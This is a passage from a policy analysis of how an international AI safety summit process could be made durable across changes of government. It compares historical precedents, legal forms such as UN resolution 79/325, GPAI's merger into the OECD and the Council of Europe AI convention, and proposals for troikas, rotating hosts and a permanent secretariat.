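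The researchers also disagree about how much design can protect organisations from wars and political upheavals. In a later article, *What Kills International Organizations?*, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni finds that outside shocks are a leading cause of organisations' deaths. Debre and Dijkstra reply that such shocks mainly endanger organisations with small staffs. Only four large organisations in their sample died, three of them following the rearmament of Germany, the Second World War and the end of the Cold War. A broader search in *The Death of Major International Organizations* found that 21 major organisations had died since 1815, though at a considerably lower rate than minor ones. Larger organisations therefore seem more likely to survive, though their staff may not be the reason.

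### Summits without a treaty or staff

The AI summits would not have qualified for any of these samples. Debre and Dijkstra count an organisation as dead once it loses its secretariat, so a series that never had one could not have entered their data. They compared small staffs with large ones, which provides little evidence about the effect of going from no staff to a few people. A process with ten employees would still belong to the small-staff group, which died more often, but it could still survive. The climate panel IPCC has worked with a small secretariat since 1988.

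Vabulas and Snidal (2020) studied bodies much more like the summits in *Cooperation under Autonomy*. These informal intergovernmental organisations, such as the G7 and the G20, hold recurrent meetings of senior representatives from at least three states. They rest on shared expectations and have no treaty or secretariat. *The new terrain of global governance* (2023), which uses a somewhat different definition, reports that informal organisations make up one-third of all organisations in operation.

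Vabulas and Snidal identified 149 informal international bodies since 1815 and checked their status in 2017. Only 19, or 13 per cent, had ended without a replacement. Another 94 were still purely informal, with an average age of 19 years. The remaining 36 had become more formal, mostly by adding a permanent secretariat. Full conversion into a formal organisation took more than 20 years on average.

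This is surprisingly good for bodies whose members could simply stop attending. Vabulas and Snidal suggest that they last because they cost little and adapt easily. The first G7 summit, at Rambouillet in France in 1975, was supposed to be a single event, but the leaders found it useful and kept meeting. In an earlier paper, *Informal Intergovernmental Organizations (IIGOs)* (2014), Vabulas and Snidal argue that states choose this form when they want flexibility, speed, ambiguity or weaker enforcement. Ambiguity and weaker enforcement make it easier to keep everyone involved but harder to act against a country or company that breaks its promises.

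The low death rate of informal bodies is not directly comparable with the 39 per cent for formal organisations. Informal bodies are younger on average, so they have had less time to fail, and those that stopped after a few meetings have probably left fewer records for researchers to find. Vabulas and Snidal count a body as dead only after ten years without activity. With a threshold of five years, the rate rises to 18 per cent.

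Their example of the Weimar Triangle also shows how much counting only which bodies survive can leave out. Germany, France and Poland formed the group in 1991. Relations among the three countries cooled after Poland's 2015 election brought the Law and Justice party to power, and the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, tried to revive the group in 2018. A cooling of that length would not be counted as the end of the group, though it is the kind of disruption that worries Zeng.

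The AI series is also unusually large for an informal body. The average body in the dataset has 24 members, and only 4 per cent have more than 100, whereas the New Delhi declaration drew 88 endorsements. Vabulas and Snidal think that bodies without a bureaucracy coordinate large memberships less effectively. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's results favour large memberships, but they concern organisations with the staff to serve them.

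### The Nuclear Security Summits and the Helsinki process

Two earlier series of meetings show in more detail how a process without a treaty can end or last. Barack Obama proposed the Nuclear Security Summits in 2009 to persuade governments to secure material that terrorists could use in a nuclear weapon. The Helsinki process was a series of Cold War meetings on security, economic cooperation and human rights in Europe. It started in 1975, when 35 states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed the Helsinki Final Act.

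| Step | Nuclear Security Summits | Helsinki process |
|---|---|---|
| First summit | Washington, April 2010 | Helsinki, August 1975 |
| Commitments | Non-binding statements and voluntary national pledges | Non-binding Final Act |
| Next meeting | Each of the first three summits named the next host | The Final Act called a meeting in Belgrade for 1977, and each follow-up meeting then agreed the next |
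| Later meetings | Seoul 2012, The Hague 2014, Washington 2016 | Belgrade 1977–78, Madrid 1980–83, Vienna 1986–89 |
| Changes of leader | Ended before Obama left office | Continued under four American presidents and four Soviet leaders |
| Unfinished work | Action plans for five existing bodies | Permanent offices from 1990 |

The nuclear summits depended heavily on Obama, and the participants planned for their end. At the last one, in 2016, they adopted action plans for the UN, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), Interpol and two smaller partnerships. Some participants also formed a contact group of officials. When Donald Trump took office in January 2017, there was no summit left for him to cancel, and these organizations already had plans to continue the technical work. But the summits had also given governments a deadline for new pledges, which technical work such as IAEA training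 courses does not.

The Helsinki process had no permanent staff for its first 15 years. The Belgrade meeting produced almost nothing of substance, but the delegations agreed to meet again in Madrid in 1980. Ronald Reagan, who had opposed the Final Act in 1975, became president while the Madrid meeting was under way. His government stayed, even after Poland's communist rulers imposed martial law. Walking out of a meeting already in progress would have been conspicuous. The delegations reached an agreement in 1983.

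In November 1990, as the Cold War was ending, the conference's participating states created a small secretariat in Prague and offices in Vienna and Warsaw. The conference became the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) in 1995. Vabulas and Snidal classify this change as a conversion into a formal organisation, although the OSCE still has no founding treaty.

Agreeing on a next meeting helped keep both series going. The Helsinki process continued this way after its Belgrade meeting failed, and the nuclear summits stopped when the leaders named no further host. No country has yet agreed to hold an AI summit after the next American president takes office in January 2029.

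Both also arranged for their unfinished work to continue, though in different ways. The nuclear summits could hand theirs to the IAEA, which had existed since 1957 and had its own inspectors and budget. AI has no comparable specialist agency, so closing the AI summits and distributing their tasks would be riskier.

The Helsinki process also had the advantage of offering something to several groups of states. The Soviet Union wanted acceptance of Europe's post-war borders, Western governments wanted commitments on human rights, and neutral countries wanted a say in European security. The nuclear summits had one main subject, which mattered more to the United States than to many of the other participants, and Russia did not attend the last summit.

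The wider agenda of the AI summits was useful because it gave France, India and many smaller countries a reason to take part. The Helsinki meetings broadened their appeal without dropping the difficult subject of human rights, because each follow-up meeting reviewed how far governments had kept all their promises. An AI process could likewise let hosts add themes while reviewing the same safety commitments at every meeting.

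### Shared interest as a rival explanation

A sceptic could say that the Helsinki process survived because both sides in the Cold War wanted to keep talking, not because of the follow-up meetings, and that they would have done so under almost any arrangement. The participants decided by consensus, so a single state could have blocked the next meeting, but none did. The Soviet Union wanted a conference on disarmament in Europe and obtained one in Madrid, while Western governments gained a regular occasion to criticise its treatment of dissidents. The nuclear summits also named the next host, but they still ended once the leaders were ready to stop.

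The Belgrade meeting is the best evidence on the other side. It had gone badly, and without a date for the Madrid meeting, the governments might have drifted apart during the tense years that followed. But they chose that date themselves, presumably because they still wanted something from the process, so we can't tell from this case whether the process survived because of its design or because of the governments' interest in it.

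The later history of the OSCE suggests that each explains something different. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, its members repeatedly failed to agree on a budget, but the organisation did not close. Its staff and offices could keep it in existence, as Debre and Dijkstra would expect, but could not make its members agree. A secretariat might carry an AI process through a few years of hostile governments in the same way. If the most powerful countries lost interest for good, the secretariat would probably keep the process running as a zombie that achieved little.

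## The legal basis of the process and who owns it

A new government can harm an international process by leaving it or by stopping it for everyone. The legal form of the process partly determines how hard it is to do either, and also affects who pays for the process and who makes its decisions. An AI Safety Process could take at least five legal forms.

A political declaration, such as the statements from the AI summits, is a text that governments endorse without taking on legal obligations. A General Assembly resolution is a decision by the UN's 193 members, each with one vote and no veto. Governments can also set up a programme inside an existing organisation, such as the OECD, and use its staff and rules. A treaty binds the states that ratify it, meaning they formally consent to it, often after a vote in parliament. A private non-profit is an association or foundation that people or companies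 set up under one country's law.

| Form | Who can create it | Who pays | How a new government leaves | What ends it for everyone | Time to set up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political declaration | Any group of governments | Mostly the host of the meeting | It ignores the text or declines to sign the next one | Nobody offers to host again | Weeks or months |
| General Assembly resolution | A majority of UN members | The UN budget and donors | It stops attending and donating | The Assembly ends the mandate or lets it lapse | 11 months to agree the terms of the UN's two AI bodies |
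| Programme inside an organisation | The organisation's members, often by consensus | Members' dues and donors | It stops taking part, or leaves the organisation | The members stop funding it | About four months for the Global Partnership on AI to join the OECD |
| Treaty | States that sign and ratify | Usually the parties | It gives formal notice and waits | The parties end it, or too many leave | More than 20 months for the Council of Europe's AI convention, without entering into force |
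| Private non-profit | Anyone | Donors | It has no membership to give up | The board closes it, or its money runs out | Weeks or months |

The summits rest on declarations, the easiest kind of agreement to abandon. A new government can refuse to sign the next declaration, as the Trump administration did in Paris, or quietly stop acting on its predecessor's promises, which other governments may take a while to notice. But it cannot stop the other governments from going ahead.

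### What the UN created in resolution 79/325

A General Assembly resolution is the legal basis for both the UN Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In September 2024, UN members agreed to create them as part of the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation. Negotiating the details took several months, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*. By 17 July 2025, the negotiators were on their fourth revised draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025).

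The final text, resolution 79/325, sets out the *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) of the two bodies. The UN General Assembly adopted it without a vote on 26 August 2025. The Dialogue first met in July 2026, more than 21 months after governments agreed to create it.

The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity for three years. Governments can nominate candidates, but the Secretary-General recommends the list and the Assembly appoints the members. A new government therefore cannot recall a scientist its predecessor nominated. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer.

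The Dialogue meets for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York, alongside an existing UN conference. For each session the president of the Assembly appoints two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, who identify the main topics and draft a summary. Safe, secure and trustworthy AI is one of the Dialogue's seven subjects, which also include human rights, open-source software and the lack of technical capacity in developing countries. Neither body's remit includes military AI.

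A government that dislikes this work has no membership to cancel. It can stay away, send a junior official or refuse to donate, but both bodies will continue. To abolish them, it would have to win a vote in the Assembly, where every country, including the United States, has one vote.

Funding is a weaker point, because the Assembly gave neither body its own budget. It asked the Secretary-General to provide secretariat support "within existing resources and mandates" and encouraged governments, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions, which they must do publicly. The two bodies therefore compete for staff with the UN's other work.

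### How the UN's two bodies could lapse

Tanner and colleagues report that participants in a July 2026 Brookings discussion saw an imbalance between the mandates of the panel and the Dialogue. The participants understood that the panel had a three-year mandate, while the Dialogue could meet only once more, in New York in May 2027.

The resolution does not make clear whether the Dialogue continues after 2027. The Assembly decided to convene it "annually" and set no end date, but chose venues only for 2026 and 2027. It also decided that the continuation of both bodies' terms of reference "may be considered and decided upon" at its 82nd session, during a review of the Global Digital Compact. A supporter could argue that the annual meetings go on until the Assembly ends them, while an opponent could answer that the Assembly authorised two meetings and that a third needs a new decision.

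Tanner and colleagues expect the review to coincide with the New York meeting in May 2027, but that doesn't fit the resolution. The Assembly's 81st session was due to open in September 2026, according to Daily Sabah's *Bangladesh's FM Rahman elected next UN General Assembly president*, so the 82nd should open in September 2027, about four months after the Dialogue's second session. By then the Dialogue will have met at all the venues in its mandate.

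To settle the Dialogue's future, the Assembly would need to extend its terms of reference and choose a venue for 2028, which would be Geneva if the alternation continues. The co-chairs of the New York session are supposed to prepare for the review by consulting governments on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. If those consultations go badly, the Assembly can postpone the decision because the wording is "may".

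Delay would help opponents of the Dialogue, who could drag out the talks without proposing to abolish it. They could not block renewal outright, because its supporters could call a vote and win it with a majority. But governments may not want a vote on a body meant to bring everyone together.

The panel has more time, because its members' terms should end between August 2028 and July 2029. This estimate assumes only that the panel had started work by July 2026, when it presented its first report. The next American president takes office in the middle of that period, so choosing the next 40 members could be an early test of the new administration's attitude to the panel.

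### How the OECD absorbed the Global Partnership on AI

A few governments started the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) and left its legal basis for later. France and Canada wanted it to do for AI what the IPCC does for climate change. They launched it in 2020 with 15 founding members, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*. The OECD hosted its secretariat, but centres in Paris and Montreal organised the expert work.

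Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI* (2024) traces many of the later problems to this arrangement. Other members felt that the two founders were in control. Governments found it nearly impossible to fund a centre belonging to another government. The founders had attracted members by keeping contributions small or voluntary, so the budget was uncertain and staff left frequently. The experts also thought they had joined to recommend policy, while several governments insisted that the experts produce only practical tools.

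The project ran into trouble without a change of government in the founding countries. Emmanuel Macron and Justin Trudeau, who had championed it, were both still in office.

GPAI's hosting arrangement was fragile too. It rested on a memorandum between Canada, France and the OECD that was due to end in December 2023. Talks on a new memorandum failed, and the members agreed to a six-month extension, according to a concept note from GPAI (2024). A working group then proposed two options. GPAI could keep its structure and move its secretariat out of the OECD, or it could merge with the OECD's AI work under the GPAI name.

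GPAI's executive council chose the merger on 7 March 2024 and approved the details on 26 June, four days before the extension ran out. Ministers had two days to object in writing, and silence counted as approval. The OECD (2024) announced the merger the following week, with 44 countries taking part.

The merger preserved GPAI's name, expert network and secretariat. It also gave the partnership access to an organisation with regular dues. Members outside the OECD gained equal standing, and the concept note describes arrangements to make their citizens eligible for jobs in the secretariat. Brookings adds that GPAI's work could now feed directly into the OECD's policy recommendations.

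GPAI gave up its independence and now works under the OECD's rules of procedure and financial regulations. Companies, trade unions, civil society groups and the expert centres can speak in its plenary, but only governments decide. They decide by consensus, so one member can hold up a report, a budget or the admission of a new country. New members must also accept the values in the OECD's recommendation on AI. This makes it harder for GPAI to become a forum for everyone, even if its existing members have equal standing.

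Zeng wants no country or organisation to own the AI Safety Process. Neither version of GPAI meets that standard, because two countries dominated the original and one organisation's rules govern its successor. The successor is still sturdier. A new French or Canadian government could cut funding for its own centre and obstruct decisions in the plenary, but it could no longer endanger the secretariat by refusing to renew a three-party memorandum.

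Brookings estimates any new international body needs at least $5–7 million a year, guaranteed for five years, or $25–35 million in total. The annual figure is close to the CHF 6 million Switzerland expects to spend on the main event in Geneva. Governments can evidently fund a summit at this level, but a five-year guarantee is harder because it runs past the next election in most democracies.

### A treaty that is slow to start and quick to leave

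The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature on 5 September 2024. The treaty covers AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three of the Council's member states, have ratified it (Council of Europe, 2024).

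Sixteen countries and the European Union had signed the treaty within a year, according to Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 20 countries and the EU as signatories, the most recent in June 2026. But it lists only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026, and the Council of Europe confirms that date. The treaty still needed four more ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council member states, because the EU is not one.

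Until a country ratifies the treaty, a new government can abandon it by doing nothing. The Biden administration signed it on the day it opened for signature, less than five months before Trump took office. The United States has not ratified it, so Trump had no binding obligation to withdraw from. A treaty therefore offers little protection between signature and ratification, a period that can easily last longer than the government that signed.

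Ratification does not prevent a quick departure either. A party can send the Council's Secretary General a notice of withdrawal at any time, and the withdrawal takes effect on the first day of the month after three months have passed since the notice arrived. If the notice arrived on 10 February, the treaty would stop binding that country on 1 June.

Leaving the treaty would still be more visible than ignoring a declaration, and the other parties could carry on through a conference assisted by the Council's secretariat. Each party would have to report on its measures within two years of joining and periodically after that. Parties from outside the Council would contribute to the cost. However, the amendment rule is awkward for a technology that changes as fast as AI. An amendment takes effect only once every party has accepted it, so one new government could hold up a change that all the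 others wanted.

This treaty would also be a poor legal basis for Zeng's process. It excludes national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also leaves out most research on systems not yet available for use, though safety institutes most want to test advanced AI at that stage.

### The American withdrawals of January 2026

On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international bodies, 31 within the UN and 35 outside it. The Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) prints the full list, and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) gives the same numbers. The order followed a review that Trump had requested in February 2025. According to a summary by the American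 Society of International Law (ASIL), Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the bodies were redundant, mismanaged, ineffective or at odds with American interests.

The bodies on Trump's withdrawal list have very different legal foundations. They include the UN climate convention, which is a treaty, and the IPCC, which is not. The list also includes a voluntary compact on carbon-free energy, the International Renewable Energy Agency, and UN departments and funds. Although the Senate had approved the climate convention in 1992, Trump ordered the withdrawal from it on his own authority, in the same document that ordered the withdrawal from the voluntary compact.

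The memorandum only started these withdrawals. Trump told agencies to act as soon as possible but within the law, so a treaty's notice period would still apply. For UN bodies, withdrawal means ending participation or funding "to the extent permitted by law". A country cannot resign from a UN department while it remains a member of the UN, so in practice it stops taking part and withholds what money it legally can.

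The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue would be in the same position if Trump turned against them. They are not on the list, and neither are the OECD and the telecommunications agency ITU, but the memorandum leaves the review open. Trump seems to have chosen bodies for the list by their subject and politics, with little regard for their legal form.

This is strong evidence that a treaty cannot hold a government determined to leave, but much weaker evidence about governments that have merely lost interest. They may stay because leaving takes effort, and we cannot tell from a list of withdrawals how often that happens. Governments that leave also sometimes return. The United States decided in 2025 to leave UNESCO for the third time, according to NE Global's *U.S. plans to exit dozens of international organizations*, so earlier administrations had rejoined twice.

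### A private non-profit body

Researchers or companies could register a private body within weeks. It would have no member governments that could withdraw, and no national election would remove its board. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the internet's domain names, has worked this way under Californian law since 1998.

But a private body also depends on the country where it is registered. It answers to that country's courts and tax authorities, and the American government supervised part of ICANN's work until 2016. A change of government there could therefore matter more to a private body than to an organisation with 193 members.

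It would also need donors. AI companies are among the most likely large donors, and they would have an interest in its conclusions. Governments might ignore its invitations or decline to share the results of their own tests. This form best suits the "community-driven" part of Zeng's proposal, but the board would own the process in practice, and someone would have to choose the board's members.

### Whether intergovernmental organisations should coordinate

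Zeng gives credible intergovernmental organisations a major role because he wants stability, which their permanent staff and wide membership could provide. Resolution 79/325 is good evidence for his view. UN members agreed to create the panel and the Dialogue while Biden was president, and they settled the terms seven months after Trump took office. By then his administration had reversed Biden's policy on AI safety. Yet no country forced a vote on the resolution, and the United States sent a speaker to the first session of the Dialogue. This is one of the few projects spanning the American change of government that went ahead as planned. It may have helped that neither body can tell governments what to do. The panel's reports have to be "non-prescriptive", and the Dialogue produces only a summary by its co-chairs.

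An organisation's own leadership also changes. António Guterres, who opened the Dialogue's first session with a call for global governance of AI, finishes his term as Secretary-General on 31 December 2026. His successor needs the support of at least nine of the Security Council's 15 members, with no veto from Britain, China, France, Russia or the United States. The Council's tenth informal poll, on 30 November, produced no such candidate, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026).

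Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica led that poll with 11 votes in favour, but two permanent members opposed her. She heads the UN's trade and development body, which is one of the 66 on Trump's list. Every other candidate also faced opposition from at least one permanent member, according to Infokava's *UN Security Council fails for 10th time to pick Guterres successor*. Mike Waltz, the American ambassador, raised the possibility of a caretaker. The UN has no procedure for starting a year without a Secretary-General (Wagenheim, 2026, *UN secretary-general race still undecided after 10 straw polls*).

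National elections can affect this contest too. Chile's government withdrew its support for former president Michelle Bachelet in March 2026, after the country's politics shifted to the right, according to News Ghana's *Four candidates make cases to lead UN from January 2027* (2026). She kept the backing of Brazil and Mexico for a time but later left the race.

The choice of Secretary-General matters for AI because the Secretary-General recommends the panel's members and finds staff for both bodies. The next full term runs for five years from January 2027, so it should cover both the review of the Dialogue and the selection of the next panel. A new Secretary-General could not repeal the resolution, but one with little interest in AI could assign fewer people to the work and justify this by citing the phrase "within existing resources".

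The veto problem varies between organisations. No country has a veto in the General Assembly, which created the two AI bodies, but five can veto the choice of the Secretary-General, who staffs them. In GPAI's plenary at the OECD, every member can block a decision. Zeng's word "credible" is little help in choosing an organisation, because China and the United States would probably disagree about which ones are credible, and the organisation with the most AI staff may not have the widest membership.

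Brookings suggests a smaller role for the UN, convening the many bodies that already work on AI without running their work through its own channels. It also advises the UN to reuse an existing body before building another, and the speed of GPAI's merger supports that advice. Brookings also argued in 2024 that the wider network of institutions provides continuity as the leadership of each rotates. This argument has held up less well, because its examples included the AI summits and the safety institutes, whose work changed considerably in 2025.

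Zeng's claim is more convincing for coordination than for decision-making. An intergovernmental organisation could keep the meetings going through several changes of government, but giving it the power to decide what counts as safe would invite its member governments to fight over its rules and leadership.

Zeng's process could also combine two of these forms. A General Assembly resolution could provide a mandate that no single government can veto, and an organisation with its own dues could supply the staff, who could continue some of the work if the mandate lapsed. If that organisation ran into trouble, the Assembly could ask another to take over. But UN members would first have to agree on a budget, which they avoided doing in 2025.

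## Choosing hosts, setting the agenda and keeping a secretariat

Whatever legal form an AI Safety Process takes, somebody has to invite participants, draft the agenda and keep track of what governments and companies promised at earlier meetings. At the AI summits, one government does nearly all of this work for a single meeting, then hands it to the next host. In their January 2025 memo, Velasco and colleagues proposed sharing the work among three successive hosts, a committee of leading AI countries and a small permanent staff. They were concerned that the series relied heavily on each host's ability to organise a complicated event quickly.

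### The design and its alternatives

The memo compares several options for each part of the summits' organisation and combines some of them.

| Part | Proposal | Alternatives and their main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Host | Regions take turns, and countries in the region bid | Fixed rotation: the next country may not be ready. Open bidding: rich countries have an advantage. Regional turns without bids: regions differ in what they can afford. Joint hosting: the hosts may deadlock |
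| Agenda | Three successive hosts follow a multi-year roadmap, which a committee of leading AI countries updates | Host alone: topics change from year to year. Parallel working groups: they cost a lot and may not fit together. Committee open to companies and civil society: it may struggle to agree, or one interest may capture it |
| Frequency | One summit a year, with a technical meeting in between | Summits every six months: too little time to prepare and to carry out promises. One summit with online meetings and working groups: it may react too slowly |
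| Staff | A small core team stays on, and each host adds its own people | Host's staff only: knowledge and records get lost. Independent secretariat: it takes money and long negotiations, and may reduce flexibility |

Bidding lets the other countries check that a candidate has the money and commitment to host. On its own it would favour rich countries, so the proposal also rotates hosting among regions. It gives preference to neutral hosts because the talks need all the major AI powers to take part.

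Under the proposal, only a core group of leading AI countries could choose the host or bid to host. The tentative list has 16 members: Australia, Canada, China, the European Union, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. It includes no country in Africa or Latin America, so rotating the summit by region would never bring it to either. Switzerland is also missing, so it could not have bid to host the 2027 summit, even though it is close to the neutral host that the authors want.

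*The AI Action Summit and beyond*, a post from the same month on the OECD's AI policy website, suggests instead that a host should have a record of work on AI governance, good relations with both the United States and China, and ideally a safety institute. It lists seven contenders, including India and Switzerland, drawn from a conference poll of over 800 people and a public consultation. These criteria suit hosting better, because a host mainly needs money and its guests' trust, which a country can have without building advanced AI.

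Velasco and colleagues want the core group to choose each host two years ahead. That gives the host time to prepare, but also leaves time for an election to change the government. The new government would inherit a public promise to hold a summit, and cancelling it would be more embarrassing than never having offered. The design includes no reserve host in case a government cancels anyway.

The gaps between summits have grown from six and a half months before Seoul to almost nine before Paris, 12 before New Delhi and 16 before Geneva, so the six-month interval that the paper describes as current practice is out of date. A slow response is now a greater danger than rushed preparation. At the technical meeting between summits, the core group would review progress, discuss an interim scientific report and prepare for the next summit. Countries outside the group might resent this, and the paper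 acknowledges the risk of a two-tier system.

The proposed method for setting the agenda draws on the European Union, where three governments that will hold the presidency in succession agree on an 18-month programme. It would combine this with a troika, a coordinating group of the previous, current and next hosts. Each host would therefore serve about three years, first preparing its summit, then running it and then advising its successor. Only one of the three governments would change at each handover.

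The committee would set the agenda on advanced AI, and the host could add any other subjects. But hosts would "retain final authority over their summit's deliverables", so a host could discuss a safety promise as the roadmap requires and then leave it out of the final declaration. The proposal allows some inconsistency on the grounds that leaders put more effort into a summit they can shape around their own priorities. The host's final authority is still the weakest point in the design if the aim is to protect safety work from a change of government.

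The core staff would partly make up for differences in the hosts' expertise. Velasco and colleagues point out that the early hosts knew a lot about advanced AI and that later hosts may know less. India, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates were not members of the institute network when Velasco and colleagues wrote. A permanent team could brief each new host on technical questions as well as procedure.

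### Building an organisation out of meetings

The memo sets out a timetable for the "reverse" path, on which the summits would gain staff and rules after the meetings had begun. In the first six months, governments would name hosts for the next three summits and start setting up a secretariat. In the next six months, they would settle who takes part, begin planning as a troika, write standard handover procedures and arrange regular contact with the UN. After a year, they would review the arrangements and decide whether the summits needed more support.

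Governments can try a small team before they commit to a large one, and they can stop at any stage. This is useful when they don't yet trust each other or know what the summits are worth. But this gradual path needs a series of small decisions, whereas a treaty needs one big decision followed by ratification. The ministers who agree to a troika may have lost office by the time somebody proposes paying for permanent staff. Their successors can then halt the project by not taking the next step, which attracts much less attention than withdrawing from an organisation.

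A year also looks optimistic. The Helsinki process took 15 years to acquire permanent staff.

### From Seoul to Paris

The present system can lose records and contacts when one summit host hands over to the next. At the second summit, held in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to present their frameworks for managing risk at the third, in Paris. British and South Korean officials had organised the Seoul meeting, so they presumably had the correspondence and knew whom to call at each company, but no standard procedure required them to pass this to France.

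Six weeks later, Britain changed government. Henry de Zoete, who had been the prime minister's adviser on AI and one of the lead British negotiators for Seoul, left his post that July. He then became one of the Oxford memo's four primary authors. Organisers of previous summits also attended the workshop that informed the memo. So some of the knowledge survived, but through personal contacts and a university that happened to be interested.

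France set up its own organisation for the Paris summit. It had an envoy (Anne Bouverot), a steering committee and regular consultations with working groups, according to Partnership on AI's *The AI Action Summit*, whose author sat on the committee. This drew in many people who had played no part in the earlier summits. The companies' deadline still stood, but no official staff were assigned to check whether the frameworks matched the promises. A draft of the summit's statement, leaked during the meeting, contained no firm commitments and barely referred to the aims of Bletchley, according to RUSI.

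Under the Oxford design, one of the Seoul hosts would have formed a troika with France and India. A core team would have kept the files and the company contacts, so de Zoete's departure would have mattered less. The handover would have listed the frameworks as unfinished. At a technical meeting in autumn 2024, the core countries could have found out which companies were behind while there was still time to press them. The committee would then have put the frameworks on the main programme in Paris.

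Under this design, France could still have called its meeting an Action Summit, held as many sessions on jobs and culture as it wanted, and left the frameworks out of the final statement. The design would probably have preserved the records and the deadline, but it could not have made Emmanuel Macron care about them as much as Rishi Sunak had.

### How a troika can fail: an illustration

Sharing control among three governments makes the agenda safer only under some decision rules. Suppose that each government in a troika has a 30 per cent chance of turning against work on safety before the next summit, and that each decides independently. The 30 per cent is invented for illustration and does not describe any real government. A single host with full control would drop the subject with a probability of 30 per cent. For the troika, the probabilities are:

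- all three governments turn: 0.3³ = 2.7 per cent
- at least two turn: 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 21.6 per cent
- at least one turns: 1 − 0.7³ = 65.7 per cent

A three-government troika is far less likely than a single host to drop AI safety from the agenda if all three must agree to drop it, and somewhat less likely if a majority can. But if every member has a veto over the agenda, one hostile government is enough, and the troika is more than twice as likely as a single host to drop the subject.

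Consensus can produce the best or the worst of these results, depending on what happens when the members disagree. If all three have to agree on a new agenda every year, any one of them can keep safety off it, and the risk of that happening is 65.7 per cent. If the old roadmap stays in force until all three agree to change it, a single objector can't remove safety, and the risk is 2.7 per cent. A multi-year roadmap is therefore most valuable when it remains in force by default.

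The choice matters even more for the committee that would set the agenda on advanced AI. If each of its 16 members has the same 30 per cent chance of turning, there is a 99.7 per cent chance that at least one will turn and a 2.6 per cent chance that nine or more will. Velasco and colleagues propose a vote on hosts but do not specify how the troika or the committee would settle a dispute over the agenda.

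These figures assume that governments decide independently, which is often false because an election in a powerful country can push several of its partners in the same direction. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of a political shift that turns all three governments at once. If it doesn't happen, each has an independent 12.5 per cent chance of turning. Each government's overall risk is still 30 per cent (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125), but the risks for the troika as a whole change.

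| Governments needed to drop the subject | Independent decisions | 20% chance of a shared shift | All always move together |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 2.7% | 20.2% | 30% |
| Two of the three | 21.6% | 23.4% | 30% |
| Any one | 65.7% | 46.4% | 30% |

The shared shift removes most of the protection of requiring all three governments to agree on a change. It barely affects majority rule, and it makes a veto less harmful because hostile governments tend to appear in the same years. If the governments always move together, a troika is no better or worse than a single host.

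A troika works best when its members face different political pressures. Rotating hosts among regions should help, since neighbours often share allies and trading partners. It would help less if American policy changed, since that would affect governments in every region.

Real governments also compromise more than those in these examples. A government that dislikes a subject might accept a shorter session on it or move it to a side event, so the work may shrink without leaving the agenda.

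### Who pays the staff and where they work

An informal series of meetings usually can't sign an employment contract or rent an office, so a government or an existing organisation has to employ the core staff. Velasco and colleagues suggest a small permanent unit alongside a team that each host appoints, but they leave open who would employ the unit's staff. Officials on loan from governments would be cheap and well connected, but a new government could recall its own. Staff on the payroll of an international organisation would be harder to remove, but they would answer to that organisation's management and members.

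Money for the secretariat could come from voluntary or assessed contributions. Governments choose how much to give in voluntary contributions, so a new government can end them at the next budget without explanation. Assessed contributions are dues that an organisation sets for each member by an agreed formula. A new government can refuse to pay them, but it then runs up a visible debt and may eventually lose its vote. The summits have no formal members to assess, so dues would have to come through an organisation that already collects them. A simpler substitute would be a written pledge to fund the staff for several years.

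Brookings estimates that a new international body would cost $5–7 million a year. Split equally among the 16 members of the proposed core group, that is roughly $310,000–440,000 each, less than a tenth of what Switzerland expects to spend on the main event in Geneva. A core team of a few people should cost even less.

The staff's location raises a different problem, because whoever houses a secretariat can influence it. The host organisation hires and promotes the staff, and the host country decides who gets a visa. Velasco and colleagues give the OECD's support for the G20 as an example of the arrangement they want, though they admit it is controversial. China belongs to the G20 but not to the OECD. If the OECD housed the AI summits' staff, Chinese officials would have to rely on records and drafts written by people whose employer answers to other governments.

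One answer to this problem is to house the staff at the UN, since China and the United States are both members. But after the American decision to leave UNESCO, a UN office could face the same distrust in Washington that an OECD office would face in Beijing. Four bodies already share the secretariat of the UN's Global Dialogue: the Secretary-General's office, the UN's technology office, ITU and UNESCO (United Nations, 2026). The Dialogue can continue if any one of them loses its funding or members, although shared responsibility can also mean that nobody is clearly in charge.

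Gerhard Andrey, a Green member of the Swiss parliament, suggests another model in Inside IT's *Parldigi direkt*. He wants Geneva to become for AI what Basel has been for banking, the place where countries negotiate rules for the largest risks. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision began in 1974 without a treaty, and its decisions still have no legal force. Its small secretariat is based at the Bank for International Settlements, and many of the staff are on loan from national authorities. China and the United States are both members of the committee.

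The Basel Committee has lasted for half a century with an arrangement quite close to the one that Velasco and colleagues propose. But its members are central banks and banking supervisors, which in many countries have some legal protection from ministers, while an AI ministry has no such protection. The safety institutes might one day play the role that central banks play in Basel, but politicians have changed the American institute's name, leadership and tasks since 2025.

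### What governments had adopted by 2026

Eighteen months after the memo, governments had adopted only the parts that needed no new organisation. In their July 2026 follow-up, Velasco and colleagues argued that the series' informal arrangements limited its long-term influence on policy. They again called for a lasting secretariat, coordinated agendas and technical meetings, so that growing public attendance would not crowd out work on advanced AI.

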